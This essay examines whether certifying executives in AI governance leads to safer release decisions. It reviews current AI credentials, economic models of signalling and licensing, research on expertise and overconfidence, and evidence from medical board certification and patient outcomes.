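# Does credentialing executives in AI produce better safety decisions?

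## What counts as an AI credential for an executive?

An AI credential is formal recognition that a person has met a standard of knowledge or conduct in building, using or overseeing artificial intelligence. It may be a certification from a professional body after an exam, or a certificate from a business school after a short course. Companies, regulators and training bodies increasingly offer such credentials, or require AI training, for the people who decide how an organisation builds and uses AI, in the hope that better-informed people will make safer choices. No published study appears to have measured whether an AI credential changes an executive's decisions, so most of the relevant evidence comes from medicine, finance and IT security, where credentials are older and researchers have measured outcomes.

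Suppose the head of products at a health company must decide whether to release a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. Her test team reports that the chatbot handled ordinary questions well but failed to give a warning on three of 400 questions that involved a dangerous combination of drugs. The team tried only 40 such questions in Spanish, and the chatbot got all of them right. The sales department has already promised customers a launch date.

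An executive can release a chatbot, release it only to pharmacists, or hold it back for more tests. Each of these is a safety decision, meaning a choice by someone with authority that changes the risk of serious harm. Restricting or withdrawing a system already in use also counts.

She needs to know some statistics. Three failures in 400 is a rate of 0.75%, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 0.2% to 2%. If patients ask 10,000 questions of this kind a week, the chatbot could miss anywhere from 20 to 200 warnings. The Spanish result of 40 right answers in a row is still compatible with a failure rate of about 7%. She also needs judgement to decide how many missed warnings to accept and to compare the chatbot with what patients do now, which may be to ask nobody. Finally, she needs the nerve to move the launch date and the power to do it, which a deputy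 who understands the report perfectly but can only pass it upwards does not have.

An exam can check whether an executive understands sampling. It is harder to see how an exam could check the other abilities that safety decisions require, and a certificate doesn't give an executive the power to postpone a launch.

### Licences, certifications and certificates of completion

A licence is a credential that the law requires before a person may do certain work, and that an authority can revoke. Doctors, for example, need years of study and exams to get a licence, and can lose their livelihood if it is taken away for misconduct. A certification is usually voluntary. A professional body awards it after an exam, and holders often have to renew it. Earning one can take anywhere from a few weeks of evening reading to years of specialist practice. A certificate of completion shows only that someone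 attended a course, not that they passed a demanding test of what they learned.

Mandatory training is a requirement set by an employer or, recently in some places, a legislature. It is not itself a credential, though it may end in a certificate. It could be an hour of video or a week of simulated emergencies, so the word "mandatory" doesn't indicate how difficult the training is.

Taking a course for an AI certification requires less than earning the certification. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and security managers, offers the *AAIA Online Review Course* to prepare people for its AI audit exam. The course takes about 11 hours, and anyone who completes it earns 11 hours of education credit. Digicomp, a training company, sets no formal admission requirements for its course on ISACA's AI security exam. To earn the AI security certification, a student must already have a security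 qualification and relevant work experience, pass the exam and agree to a code of ethics.

People also speak of certifying organisations and machines. *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps towards a robust AI* (2024), from the Schwartz Reisman Institute in Toronto, defines certification as an independent body's attestation that an organisation, or its personnel, systems or products, meets specified standards. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, applies to organisations. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor in the field, it requires an AI policy established by top management and a systematic method for assessing AI risk. An auditor who certifies the health company against the standard attests that it has such arrangements. The certificate does not show that the head of products can read the drug-combination figures or that the chatbot is safe. The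 experts convened by the institute wanted joint certifications that would cover both the management system and the product.

### What is on offer in late 2026

The AI credentials described here are all certifications or certificates of completion, not licences. The broadest is the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) from the IAPP, an association that originally focused on data privacy. Training Camp's *The Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional Certification Explained*, a commercial guide, dates it to 2024 and lists no prerequisites, so an executive can pay and sit the exam.

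The four parts of the syllabus cover the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply, governing AI development, and governing deployment and use. The last part includes weighing risks when deciding whether to deploy, which is exactly the product chief's problem. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) advises at least 30 hours of study. All the questions are multiple choice, and some are based on case studies. One sample question asks what makes an AI system explainable, and another asks for the main purpose of an impact assessment. These test vocabulary more than how to handle an awkward report, though the case studies may well come closer.

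According to IAPP's *Certification FAQs*, candidates need 300 on a scale from 100 to 500, with no minimum for any section, so a candidate could do badly on deployment and still pass. Unlike course providers that mark their own students, the IAPP keeps exam writing separate from its training business, as its accreditation requires, and instructors never see the questions.

IAPP claims on its certification page, *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*, that a holder "can ensure safety and trust" in the development and deployment of AI. That seems much too strong for an exam of 100 multiple-choice questions, of which 85 are scored. The study guide's more modest phrase, "a fundamental understanding of AI governance", better describes what passing shows.

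ISACA's credentials, by contrast, require candidates to already hold another qualification. For Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA), ISACA accepts CISA, its certification for information systems auditors, or, for people who work in IT audit or advice, one of a list of accounting and internal audit qualifications. For Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM), candidates need one of two security certifications, CISM or CISSP, according to ISACA's *How do I become AAISM certified?* The AIGP price below comes from the order page for IAPP's *AIGP Exam*. The ISACA prices come from two vendors, Tech Jacks Solutions for the audit exam and Training Camp for the security exam.

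| Credential | Who may take it | Exam | Price (member / non-member) | Continuing education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP (IAPP) | Anyone | 100 questions, 2.75 hours | $649 / $799 | 20 credits per two-year term |
| AAIA (ISACA) | Holders of CISA or a listed audit or accounting qualification | 90 questions, 2.5 hours | $459 / $599 | 10 hours on AI a year |
| AAISM (ISACA) | Holders of CISM or CISSP | 90 questions, 2.5 hours | $459 / $599 | 30 hours over three years |

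ISACA adds a $50 application fee. Holders renew all three credentials by paying and studying. IAPP members renew as part of their membership, and others pay $250 a term. The *Certification* entry for the audit credential in O*NET OnLine, a public database of occupations, lists a three-year cycle with no second exam. If an AIGP holder skips the credits or the fee, the IAPP suspends the credential until it is reinstated. The holder can still approve AI products during the suspension, whereas a doctor without a licence has to stop practising.

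In April 2026 ISACA opened the exam for another credential, Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR). ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals to govern, assess and manage* lists the entry requirements as experience in IT risk or advisory work and one of 25 existing certifications. The exam has 90 questions, and ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIR exam?* breaks them down as 42% on running a risk programme, 37% on governance and 21% on the life cycle of an AI system. The tasks include judging a proposed use of AI against the organisation's risk appetite (the amount of risk its leaders have agreed to accept), reporting AI risk to the board, and checking the human oversight at critical decision points. This is close to the chatbot case, except that the AAIR holder would be the adviser who writes the memo for the head of products.

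*AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reported in October that ISACA also plans a certification in AI governance for early 2027 and is taking applications for a trial version. Chris Dimitriadis, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, described it to reporters as an umbrella over the work of security, audit and risk staff. His description makes it sound like another credential for specialists, though more senior ones.

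Universities and directors' associations sell executives and directors short AI courses, typically a few days in a classroom or a few weeks online, which usually end in a certificate of completion. These courses may teach a good deal, and arguing over a case with peers could be better practice for a release decision than a multiple-choice exam. But a director can get the certificate without taking part in the discussion. Some products fall between these courses and exam-based credentials. For example, the publisher of the trade magazine Compliance Week advertises a certification titled Leadership Professional in AI Governance.

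### Who takes them, and what directors know

There is little evidence on who holds these credentials. The IAPP counts more than 41,000 holders of its certifications, but that total combines the AIGP with three privacy programmes. The news site AlgeriaTech puts AIGP holders at fewer than 4,000, but this figure is second-hand and deserves little weight. At the launch in 2024, the IAPP announced that over 4,000 people had signed up for the training, which doesn't show how many passed. Maundrill reported that Dimitriadis called uptake of ISACA's AI training positive, but her article gives no count of people who hold the credentials.

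Indirect evidence suggests that AI credentials mainly go to specialists. ISACA's entry rules exclude nearly every chief executive who did not start in audit, security or risk. The AIGP is open to anyone, but demand for it seems to come from privacy and legal departments. Teresa Troester-Falk's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* describes employers asking privacy staff to help lead AI governance before anyone has decided which parts they are responsible for. When IAPP (2025) asked which functions have or will get additional responsibility for AI governance, 57% of answers named privacy, 55% legal and 53% security. Executive leadership came sixth, at 38%.

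The IAPP, which has the most general AI exam, now treats executives as a separate group. On 30 September 2026 it published a map of the AI governance workforce, which Ashley Casovan introduced in *AI Governance Skills Framework*. Part I covers the executives who answer for oversight, and Part II covers the professionals who do the supporting work. Casovan and her colleagues drew on four years of IAPP surveys and on public job profiles from January to July 2026, and sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. Job profiles are good evidence of what employers ask for, but they don't show whether people who fit them make safer decisions. The framework also doesn't yet tie its profiles to any education standard, which Casovan says will have to wait until the market matures.

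Surveys suggest that directors could use an AI credential. In October, *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge* (Hodge, 2026) reported on a survey by the accounting firm PwC, which found that directors do not understand how AI works or how it creates value, and that boards do not think highly of the information behind their strategy. A month later, *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026) reported that boards expect keeping pace with AI and other emerging technologies to be their most significant challenge. But these surveys collect opinions, and directors who say they are struggling may know more than those who say they are fine.

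The board's lack of AI knowledge may also be a smaller problem than a lack of suitable metrics, which training directors would not fix. Captain Compliance's *Unveiling the Future of AI Governance*, a vendor's summary of a 2025 IAPP report, lists the obstacles that organisations named in reporting on AI governance. Some 32% named the board's lack of AI literacy, while 61% said they had no metrics fit to put before a board.

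### How to tell whether a credential did anything

Certified people often look better than uncertified ones, but the certification may not be the reason. In *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26*, Kanthasamy and Jones (2025) surveyed more than 1,600 people in the IAPP's community and found higher median pay among those with an IAPP certification, and higher still among those with several. The certification may have made them more valuable. It may also be that ambitious people sit exams, and that rich employers pay both the fees and the higher salaries. A difference that existed before anyone took the credential is a selection effect, and Kanthasamy and Jones caution that their figures do not prove cause. If a credential only identifies people who were already better, it can still help an employer choose whom to hire, but it won't help a regulator who hopes to improve everyone by sending them on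 the course.

A training effect is a change in the person that comes from preparing for the credential or from holding it. For example, a head of products might learn while studying that a report of 40 clean answers proves little, and from then on send such reports back for more testing. To show this effect, a researcher would need to know what the head of products would have done without the course, which nobody can observe directly.

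One way around this is a natural experiment, where a rule change or an accident splits similar people into groups. For example, a regulator might require a certification for every head of AI products appointed from 1 January. People appointed in December and January are probably much alike in other respects, so if the January group later has fewer serious incidents, the requirement is a plausible cause. The comparison fails if companies rush their weakest candidates through in December, so a careful researcher would check for that.

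A process measure records whether somebody took a recommended step, such as commissioning more Spanish tests before the launch, but not whether any patient came to harm. Researchers like process measures because steps are frequent and easy to log, while disasters are rare and may take years to surface. The risk is that a credential teaches people to take the step and file the paperwork without making patients any safer.

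## By what routes could a credential change a decision?

Even if a credential teaches nothing, it can improve decisions by changing who gets the job, provided weaker candidates tend to fail the exam. It could also change its holders, who may learn something, adopt a profession's norms of conduct, fear losing the credential, or gain enough standing to refuse a launch. But a credential can do harm if holders become overconfident, their colleagues stop checking their work, companies treat the certificate as a formality, or the requirement keeps good candidates out. These mechanisms have different observable effects, so a researcher can sometimes tell them apart.

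### Screening

Suppose 1,000 people want jobs like that of the head of products, and 300 of them have sound judgment, meaning they would usually make the right call on a report like hers. All 1,000 take an exam, and 80% of the sound candidates and 40% of the rest pass. The credential then goes to 240 sound candidates and 280 others, so 46% of the people who hold it are sound. Of the 480 who fail, only 60, or 12.5%, are sound. A survey would show that certified people were nearly four times as likely to be sound as those who failed, although nobody learned anything from the exam.

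An employer who picks a credential holder at random has a 46% chance of getting a sound decision-maker, compared with 30% for one who picks at random from all the candidates. Even with the credential, the employer is still more likely than not to hire someone unsound.

Retakes shrink the gain. If everyone who fails tries again, with the same chance of passing each time, then after three attempts 99.2% of the sound candidates hold the credential, but so do 78.4% of the rest.

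| Attempts per person | Sound holders | Other holders | Sound share of holders | Sound share of those who never pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 280 | 46% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 298 | 549 | 35% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 300 | 646 | 32% | 0.2% |

When candidates have three attempts at an exam, an employer learns little from a pass but a great deal from three failures. However, an outsider usually can't tell someone who failed three times from someone who never sat the exam. Real candidates also study between attempts, and some may develop sounder judgment as they do, in which case credentialing would train candidates as well as screen them.

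If credentials worked only by screening, holders would make better decisions than non-holders, but they would decide no better after the exam than before it. People who barely passed would also do about as well as people who barely failed, since the two groups were similar to begin with.

### Signalling

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how employers can sensibly reward education that doesn't make workers more productive. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer believes that anyone above a certain level of education is worth 2, and pays accordingly.

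If that level is 1.5 units, a less productive worker who reaches it earns 2 and spends 1.5, which leaves 0.5, so she does better to stay uneducated and earn 1. A more productive worker spends only 0.75 and keeps 1.25, so she does better to get the education. Only the productive workers get educated, which confirms the employer's belief. Any level between 1 and 2 sorts workers equally well, but a higher level costs the productive workers more. If the two groups are equally large, everybody would be better off without the signal, because the employer would then pay all workers the average of 1.5.

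The sorting depends on education being easier for more able people. If it were equally hard for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Spence adds that the difficulty may depend on one kind of ability and not another, so a good signal for one job may be useless for a different one. This seems a serious problem for AI credentials. The AIGP exam is easy for a privacy lawyer who has spent ten years reading regulations, and hard for an engineer who has spent ten years testing models. Passing it early and easily would then be a sign of familiarity with legal vocabulary, not of willingness to postpone a launch that the sales department had already promised. A researcher could check this by comparing exam scores with the quality of later release decisions and with the candidates' previous careers.

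### When the job requires the credential

If a company or a regulator makes the credential a condition of becoming head of AI products, everyone in the post has it, so nobody can use it to tell one head of products from another. It shows only that each of them passed once. Even that may be a low bar, because people whose jobs depend on an exam will keep retaking it. In the invented example, the share of holders who are sound then falls back towards the 30% found among the original candidates, unless attempts are limited. A body that earns money from exams has a financial reason not to limit them.

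Spence found the same possibility in his own model. Suppose 70% of workers are less productive, so that the average worker is worth 1.3. An employer who thinks anyone without a certificate is worth 1 will pay 1.3 to holders and 1 to the rest. Everyone then gets the certificate as long as it costs less than 0.3, and the employer pays 1.3 to the same mix of workers as before. Spence described the result as "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information".

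A certificate requirement can last a long time because nothing happens to discredit it. An employer who appoints only certificate holders never sees how other people would have done. In an ordinary job the employer at least finds out fairly soon how good the holders are, but a health company may wait years to learn whether its head of products makes sound decisions, if it ever does.

### Minimum standards and the pool of candidates

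The main economic case for requiring a credential concerns people who can't judge quality for themselves. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used the car market to show what may happen when buyers can't tell good from bad. They pay a price that reflects average quality, so good sellers who could do better elsewhere leave, which lowers the average and then the price. Leland (1979), in *Quacks, lemons and licensing*, asked whether a minimum standard would help.

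The blog Healthcare Economist explains his model step by step. Sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and better sellers have better alternatives. In an example with invented numbers, only sellers up to 0.6 stay in the trade at the going price, so average quality is 0.3. A licence that excludes everyone below 0.2 raises the average to 0.4 and at first cuts the number of sellers by a third. Buyers will now pay more because sellers are better and scarcer, and the higher price brings back some of the better sellers who had left. If everyone from 0.2 to 0.7 now stays, average quality is 0.45 and there are a sixth fewer sellers than at the start.

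Buyers gain overall if they value the extra quality more than they lose from the scarcity. According to the blog's summary, licensing helps most when buyers care a lot about quality, would buy nearly as much at a higher price, and can get better quality at little extra cost. The blogger thinks medicine meets the first two conditions but not the third. AI release decisions look similar because mistakes can do great harm, companies need someone to decide, and people with sound judgment are probably scarce.

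Other economists are less favourable to standards. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that the "lemons" problem is general but found that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable. Leland's case that licensing always helps no longer held when Metzger assumed that sellers' opportunity costs decrease. *Regulation of charlatans in high skill professions* makes a stronger argument, that a standard lowers overall welfare because it reduces the supply of skill. Jonathan Berk, a co-author, told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) that prices already fall to reflect the risk of hiring a charlatan, and that forcing charlatans out reduces competition. That argument works for a customer who chooses a financial adviser and pays less because of the risk. It is much weaker for a patient who asks a chatbot about her medicines, because she did not choose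 the head of products and was not offered a lower price for the risk.

It also matters who sets the standard. Leland thought that a profession that sets its own standard would probably set it too high, since its members gain from scarcity. But when the sellers choose which test to take, as candidates for voluntary AI credentials do, the danger is that the standard will be too low. According to the economic analysis in *Test Design*, simple pass/fail certificates then tend to dominate the market. An AIGP candidate who scores 310, for example, receives the same credential as one who scores 480. In the same analysis, a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would raise the standard, while a monopoly certifier would set a higher standard and test fewer people. AI credentials may therefore be too easy while they are voluntary and become too exclusive if a law makes them compulsory.

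A requirement can reduce the number of candidates or make them more alike. In the one-attempt version of the screening example, it excludes 60 of the 300 sound deciders. If a regulator demanded ISACA's security credential, every head of AI products would have a background in security, and the engineers, doctors and pharmacists who might have spotted the dangerous drug combination would be ineligible. Signs of these effects would be fewer applicants per post, longer vacancies, higher pay, and appointees with more similar careers.

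### What teaching can do

A course can teach facts and methods directly, but good judgement is harder to teach. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Klein had studied fire commanders who could sense how a fire would spread, while Kahneman had studied the errors of experts. Despite these different backgrounds, they agreed that skilled intuition needs signs that reliably go with what happens next, and long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

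Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both, and some could detect a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. Researchers interviewed them to find out which signs they used and turned the answers into a training programme for new nurses. Experts on world politics have neither, and in one long study their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise appears only under particular conditions. Those conditions can hold for one part of a job and not another, so an auditor may be an expert on accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

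Some safety decisions about AI meet the conditions. If the head of products releases the chatbot to 200 pharmacists who report every missed warning the same day, she will soon learn which test results go with missed warnings. Decisions about when to undo an update or how strict to make a filter also meet the conditions if errors show up within hours and somebody checks them.

An executive may release a system with new abilities to the whole public only a few times in a career, each time with a different system, and the harm may be rare or slow to appear. Some harm may also go unreported, because a patient who never got a warning doesn't know that she should complain. An executive who holds a system back never finds out whether it would have hurt anyone.

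Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease. Similarly, if a careless launch has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident, an executive who makes ten careless launches has about a 60% chance of seeing no serious incident. If she sees none, she may well conclude that the safety team worries too much.

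Where intuition is unreliable, a course can teach people to calculate instead, but it is less certain that they will. In a 1971 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, statisticians and methodologists, including two authors of statistics textbooks, chose poor sample sizes for realistic experiments when they relied on intuition, although they knew the rules. A head of products who has learned that 40 right answers in Spanish prove little may forget it when she sees a column of 40 ticks. She would probably be safer if she always worked out the range, or if the company set a release threshold before the results came in.

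Fixed rules often beat experts where the cues are weak, mainly because rules are consistent. But Kahneman and Klein point out that a good rule needs enough similar past cases and fairly stable conditions. New AI systems often lack both. Kahneman and Klein also recommend the premortem, a method of Klein's that a course could teach in an afternoon. A team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and each member takes two minutes to write down why.

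If a credential changed decisions through teaching, the same person would handle the same kind of report differently after the course. The improvement would be largest among those who learned most and would appear only on the topics the course covered.

### Overconfidence

A course may also make people feel like experts. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015) asked people about financial terms, some of them invented. People who thought highly of their own financial knowledge were more likely to claim to know the invented terms, regardless of their actual knowledge. Warning participants that some terms were fictitious did not weaken the link. Boosting people's sense of their expertise in geography led them to claim familiarity with places that do not exist.

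The follow-up evidence supports this, though most of it comes from the same team. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning pooled 17 of their own studies in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (2024). Real knowledge made people modestly less likely to claim to know invented terms, while feeling like an expert made them more likely to. No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the 2015 experiments. That is a reason for some caution, since only about half of originally significant claims replicate, according to a 2026 estimate reported on Replication Index, a researcher's blog.

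Claiming to know a fake term also doesn't show that someone would approve a dangerous chatbot. In *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* (2021), a different group reported that overclaiming had a medium-sized correlation with confidence but no relation to appetite for risk.

A little instruction may be enough to raise confidence. In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence* (2022), people who watched a three-minute video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one themselves. A morning of slides on AI could have a similar effect on an executive. Some of the overconfidence might also predate the course. In *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (2025), Mayiwar, Løhre and colleagues repeated part of an earlier study and again found that association. If people who want status also collect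 credentials, credential holders will be overconfident on average even if the course had no effect.

A demanding exam might do the opposite. The review *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (2023) reports that people who perform poorly often overestimate how well they did, in medicine as well as in logic and grammar. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths repeated the best-known study of this pattern on a large scale and concluded, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, that weak performers are less sensitive to evidence about whether their answers are right. Such people need somebody else to mark their work, which happens with an exam but not with a certificate of completion.

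Researchers can detect overconfidence by measuring calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. If a course is doing harm, credential holders' confidence rises faster than their accuracy, and they consult specialists less often than before. Experiments with people who use AI could test whether AI training has this effect.

### Norms, the fear of loss and standing to say no

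A code of ethics, like the one ISACA's AI security candidates accept, can influence people even when they don't expect anyone to check on them. A head of products might come to think that a professional does not release a medical chatbot after testing it on only 40 questions in Spanish. Doctors learn norms like that over years of working with other doctors. Someone who studies alone for an exam has few colleagues to learn them from, so this route looks weak for most AI credentials. If it did work, credential holders at different companies would behave alike on matters no law covers, and would continue to do so after their credentials lapsed.

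A credential that an executive can lose may make her more careful, provided that somebody notices the bad decision, the issuing body is willing to act, and losing the credential would matter to her. If a reckless release carries a one-in-fifty chance of losing a credential worth $50,000 to her, the expected penalty is $1,000, which is probably less than the bonus for launching on time. Boards may also be reluctant to punish members of their own profession. In *The Licensing Racket*, Allensworth draws on four years of interviews to argue that American licensing boards too often put professionals ahead of public safety. If fear of losing a credential affects decisions, holders should become more careful when enforcement begins or when a board publicly revokes someone's credential, while holders of credentials that are never revoked should not change. A law can also make a named manager answerable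 without requiring a credential.

A credential could give its holder's objections more standing. This matters because objections tend to fade once an organisation has committed itself to a plan, a problem that Kahneman and Klein thought the premortem could ease. A head of products who says that her professional body's standards forbid the launch may be harder to overrule than one who says that she is worried. But the company can still avoid her objection if it is free to hand the decision to an uncertified deputy. A legal requirement would prevent this, since any replacement would need the credential too, although it would also make the credential useless for comparing candidates. If credentials work this way, holders should record more objections and postpone more launches even when they know no more than they did before. The effect should be larger among middle managers than among chief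 executives, who already have the power to say no.

### False assurance and box-ticking

A credential can make decisions worse, even when its holders are better than average, if other people check those decisions less. Suppose that unsound heads of products approve every dangerous release and sound ones approve none, and that an outside reviewer catches 60% of the dangerous releases the head approves. With uncertified heads, 70% of whom are unsound, 28% of dangerous releases reach the public. With certified heads, 54% of whom are unsound, the figure falls to about 22%. But if the board decides that a certified head no longer needs an outside reviewer, it rises to 54%, almost double the figure for uncertified heads with a reviewer. Evidence of this effect would be fewer outside reviews and fewer questions from directors after a certified person took over, with incidents flat or rising.

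In box-ticking, a company gets its executives certified to satisfy a regulator, an insurer or a customer, and otherwise carries on as before. Certificates would cluster just before a deadline, and most companies would choose the easiest course. Process measures would improve because more impact assessments would be on file, but companies would postpone or restrict the same share of launches as before. That share could also stay the same because a company's decisions were already good, so a researcher would have to read the test reports from before each launch to tell the difference.

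## Do certified doctors' patients do better?

In the United States, patients of certified doctors die somewhat less often than patients of uncertified ones, and doctors who score well on certification exams lose fewer patients than those who score badly. But when one medical board made its doctors renew their certification, their patients' health did not measurably improve. Medical exams seem to be good at identifying better doctors, but it is much less certain that they make doctors better, because few researchers have been able to test this.

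### How board certification works

American doctors need a state licence to practise, and can also get certified by the board for their specialty. The American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS) oversees 24 of these boards, which certify nearly a million doctors, according to ABMS's *A Narrative Review of the Development and Outcomes* (2024). Most of the research concerns the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies internists, doctors who treat adults for conditions such as diabetes and heart failure. To be certified by ABIM, a doctor must finish medical school and accredited hospital training, hold an unrestricted licence and pass an exam.

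The law does not require certification, but many hospitals do. In a 2018 survey that ABMS cites, 71% of 850 hospital staff who check doctors' qualifications said their hospital required certification, although more than 40% said their hospital allowed exceptions.

Doctors certified by ABIM before 1990 kept their certificates for life. Certificates issued since then last ten years, and doctors who hold them must complete further education and pass another assessment to stay certified, a process called maintenance of certification. Many of these doctors came to resent the system. Gilman, Miller and Goldstein (2017), in *Board Certification*, describe an "open revolt" in 2014, when ABIM wanted an assessment every two years as well as an exam every ten.

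In 2022 ABIM introduced an alternative to the ten-year exam, the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment (LKA). Doctors answer up to 30 open-book questions a quarter and find out immediately whether they were right. After five years they pass or fail. ABIM reported in August 2026 that more than 92,000 doctors were taking part, and that 85% of those due for an assessment had chosen the LKA over the exam. The LKA is less demanding than the exam but more demanding than the main AI credentials, which holders renew without a test.

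Medicine has the most research on credentials, mainly because doctors' work leaves records. Pennsylvania, for example, makes every hospital report each discharge, including the patient's illnesses, the doctor in charge and whether the patient died. Researchers can match those reports to a board's records of who passed which exam. Nobody keeps a comparable record of executives' decisions to release AI systems.

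ABIM's August report also describes a review of 44 studies, covering more than a million doctors in several countries. Doctors who scored higher on licensing and certification exams tended to have lower patient mortality, better prescribing and fewer complaints to regulators. ABIM calls the review independent. Its authors came from outside ABIM, at the University of Ottawa and the Medical Council of Canada, but the council has an interest in the findings because it runs exams for Canadian doctors.

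### Certified and uncertified doctors

The simplest comparison is between doctors who have a certificate and doctors who never got one. *Associations between initial American Board of Internal Medicine certification* (Norcini, Weng and colleagues, 2022) compared the two groups using 184,115 admissions to Pennsylvania hospitals between 2012 and 2017. All the patients had a heart attack or heart failure and were treated by a general internist. Of the 2,575 internists, 337 had never been certified. The in-hospital death rate was 2.6% for the certified doctors' patients and 3.4% for the others'.

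The uncertified doctors were about eight years older on average, and they worked more often in rural hospitals and in hospitals that saw fewer such patients. Their patients also had slightly more additional illnesses. After adjusting for these differences, Norcini and colleagues estimated that mortality was 15.9% lower among certified doctors' patients, or about five fewer deaths per 1,000. The estimate changed little when they compared only doctors within the same hospital, which largely rules out the explanation that better hospitals hire certified doctors.

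Norcini and colleagues point out that the effect is similar in size to that of aspirin after a heart attack, which cuts deaths by 23%. But the evidence for aspirin comes from a randomized trial, and doctors aren't certified at random. A doctor without a certificate may have failed the exam, never finished accredited training, or seen no reason to apply, and each of those could reflect something about her that isn't in the hospital records. The records also lacked clinical details such as how well each patient's heart was pumping.

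In the same study, mortality was 18.9% lower among patients of doctors who had renewed their certification than among patients of doctors who had let it lapse. This difference is even harder to interpret, since a doctor may let a certificate lapse because she failed the test, is ill or is winding down her practice. Norcini and colleagues say they don't know whether the advantage comes from the education, the assessment or both, and it could also come from neither.

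Earlier comparisons had conflicting results. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* describes one that covered 101,251 heart attack patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mostly covers people over 65. Certified doctors were more likely to follow recommended steps such as giving aspirin, but their patients were no more likely to survive, so measuring only those steps would have made certification look successful.

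### Exam scores within the same hospital

Comparing doctors by exam score avoids some of these problems, because they have all finished the same kind of training and sat the same exam. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied 6,898 new hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating patients admitted to hospital. These doctors had finished training between 2016 and 2018 and treated Medicare patients during 455,120 admissions.

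The analysis compared doctors who worked at the same hospital. Patients usually see whichever hospitalist is on duty, so doctors with high and low scores at one hospital should treat similar patients. These doctors also share nurses, equipment and specialists.

Overall, 3.5% of patients died within seven days of admission. The rate was 8.0% lower (95% confidence interval 3.1% to 13.0%) for patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores than for patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, or roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions. Readmissions within seven days were 9.3% lower. By day 30, the gap in deaths had shrunk to 3.5%, and there was no difference in readmissions. Length of stay did not differ either. The gap in deaths would fade if the hospitalist matters most in the first few days, but also if the seven-day figure were partly luck.

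Gray and colleagues also examined the ratings supervisors gave these doctors at the end of their training. The ratings predicted none of the outcomes, not even the rating for medical knowledge, which is what the exam tests. Patients of doctors with high overall ratings had 2.7% higher seven-day mortality than patients of doctors with low ratings, but the confidence interval ran from 5.2% lower to 10.6% higher. That interval is wide, so the ratings may still contain some information, though probably less than the exam. It is surprising that a written test predicted outcomes better than supervisors who had watched the doctors work for years. Perhaps supervisors are reluctant to give bad marks to people they know.

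High scorers asked specialists for advice 2.4% more often, so knowing more doesn't seem to have made doctors less willing to ask for help. This is some reassurance for anyone who worries that a demanding exam will make executives overconfident.

ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) claims that "you can draw a straight line" from good exam results to good patient outcomes. That claim is stronger than the study supports. High scorers may also be more careful or have trained at better hospitals, and either could save lives even if the knowledge the exam measures does not.

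ABIM (2025) found a similar gap with the LKA in a study of more than 4,000 hospitalists and 260,000 admissions. Seven-day mortality was 8% lower for doctors in the top quarter of LKA scores than for those in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 admissions. However, the doctors treated these patients in the two years before starting the LKA, so taking it cannot have caused the difference.

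*Marketing Disguised as Science Embarrasses Everyone Involved*, an article in Sensible Medicine, a newsletter for doctors, calls the timing the study's most glaring problem. That would be true if the study were meant to show that the LKA teaches doctors anything, but the timing matters less if the study is used as evidence that the LKA can identify better doctors.

The article's other objections are harder to answer. Doctors chose whether to enrol, so those in the study may not be typical. Other researchers making different but reasonable choices in the analysis might have found no difference. A hospitalist is also only one of many influences on whether a very sick patient survives the week, and Sensible Medicine dismisses a difference of 0.4 percentage points as "pure noise". The confidence interval, from 0.5 to 7.7 fewer deaths per 1,000, nearly includes zero. But Gray and colleagues had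 found a gap of about 8% with a different exam a year earlier, which makes chance less likely. The studies could still share a flaw, because Gray worked on both and they used similar methods.

Sensible Medicine also reports that doctors in the second and third quarters had 3.8 and 3.9 fewer deaths per 1,000 than those in the bottom quarter, almost the same as the top quarter's 4.1. If this pattern is real, the assessment identifies a weak group at the bottom, and the doctors with the best scores are no safer than those in the middle. Reporting results as pass or fail would then be reasonable, as long as the pass mark is high enough to fail the weak group.

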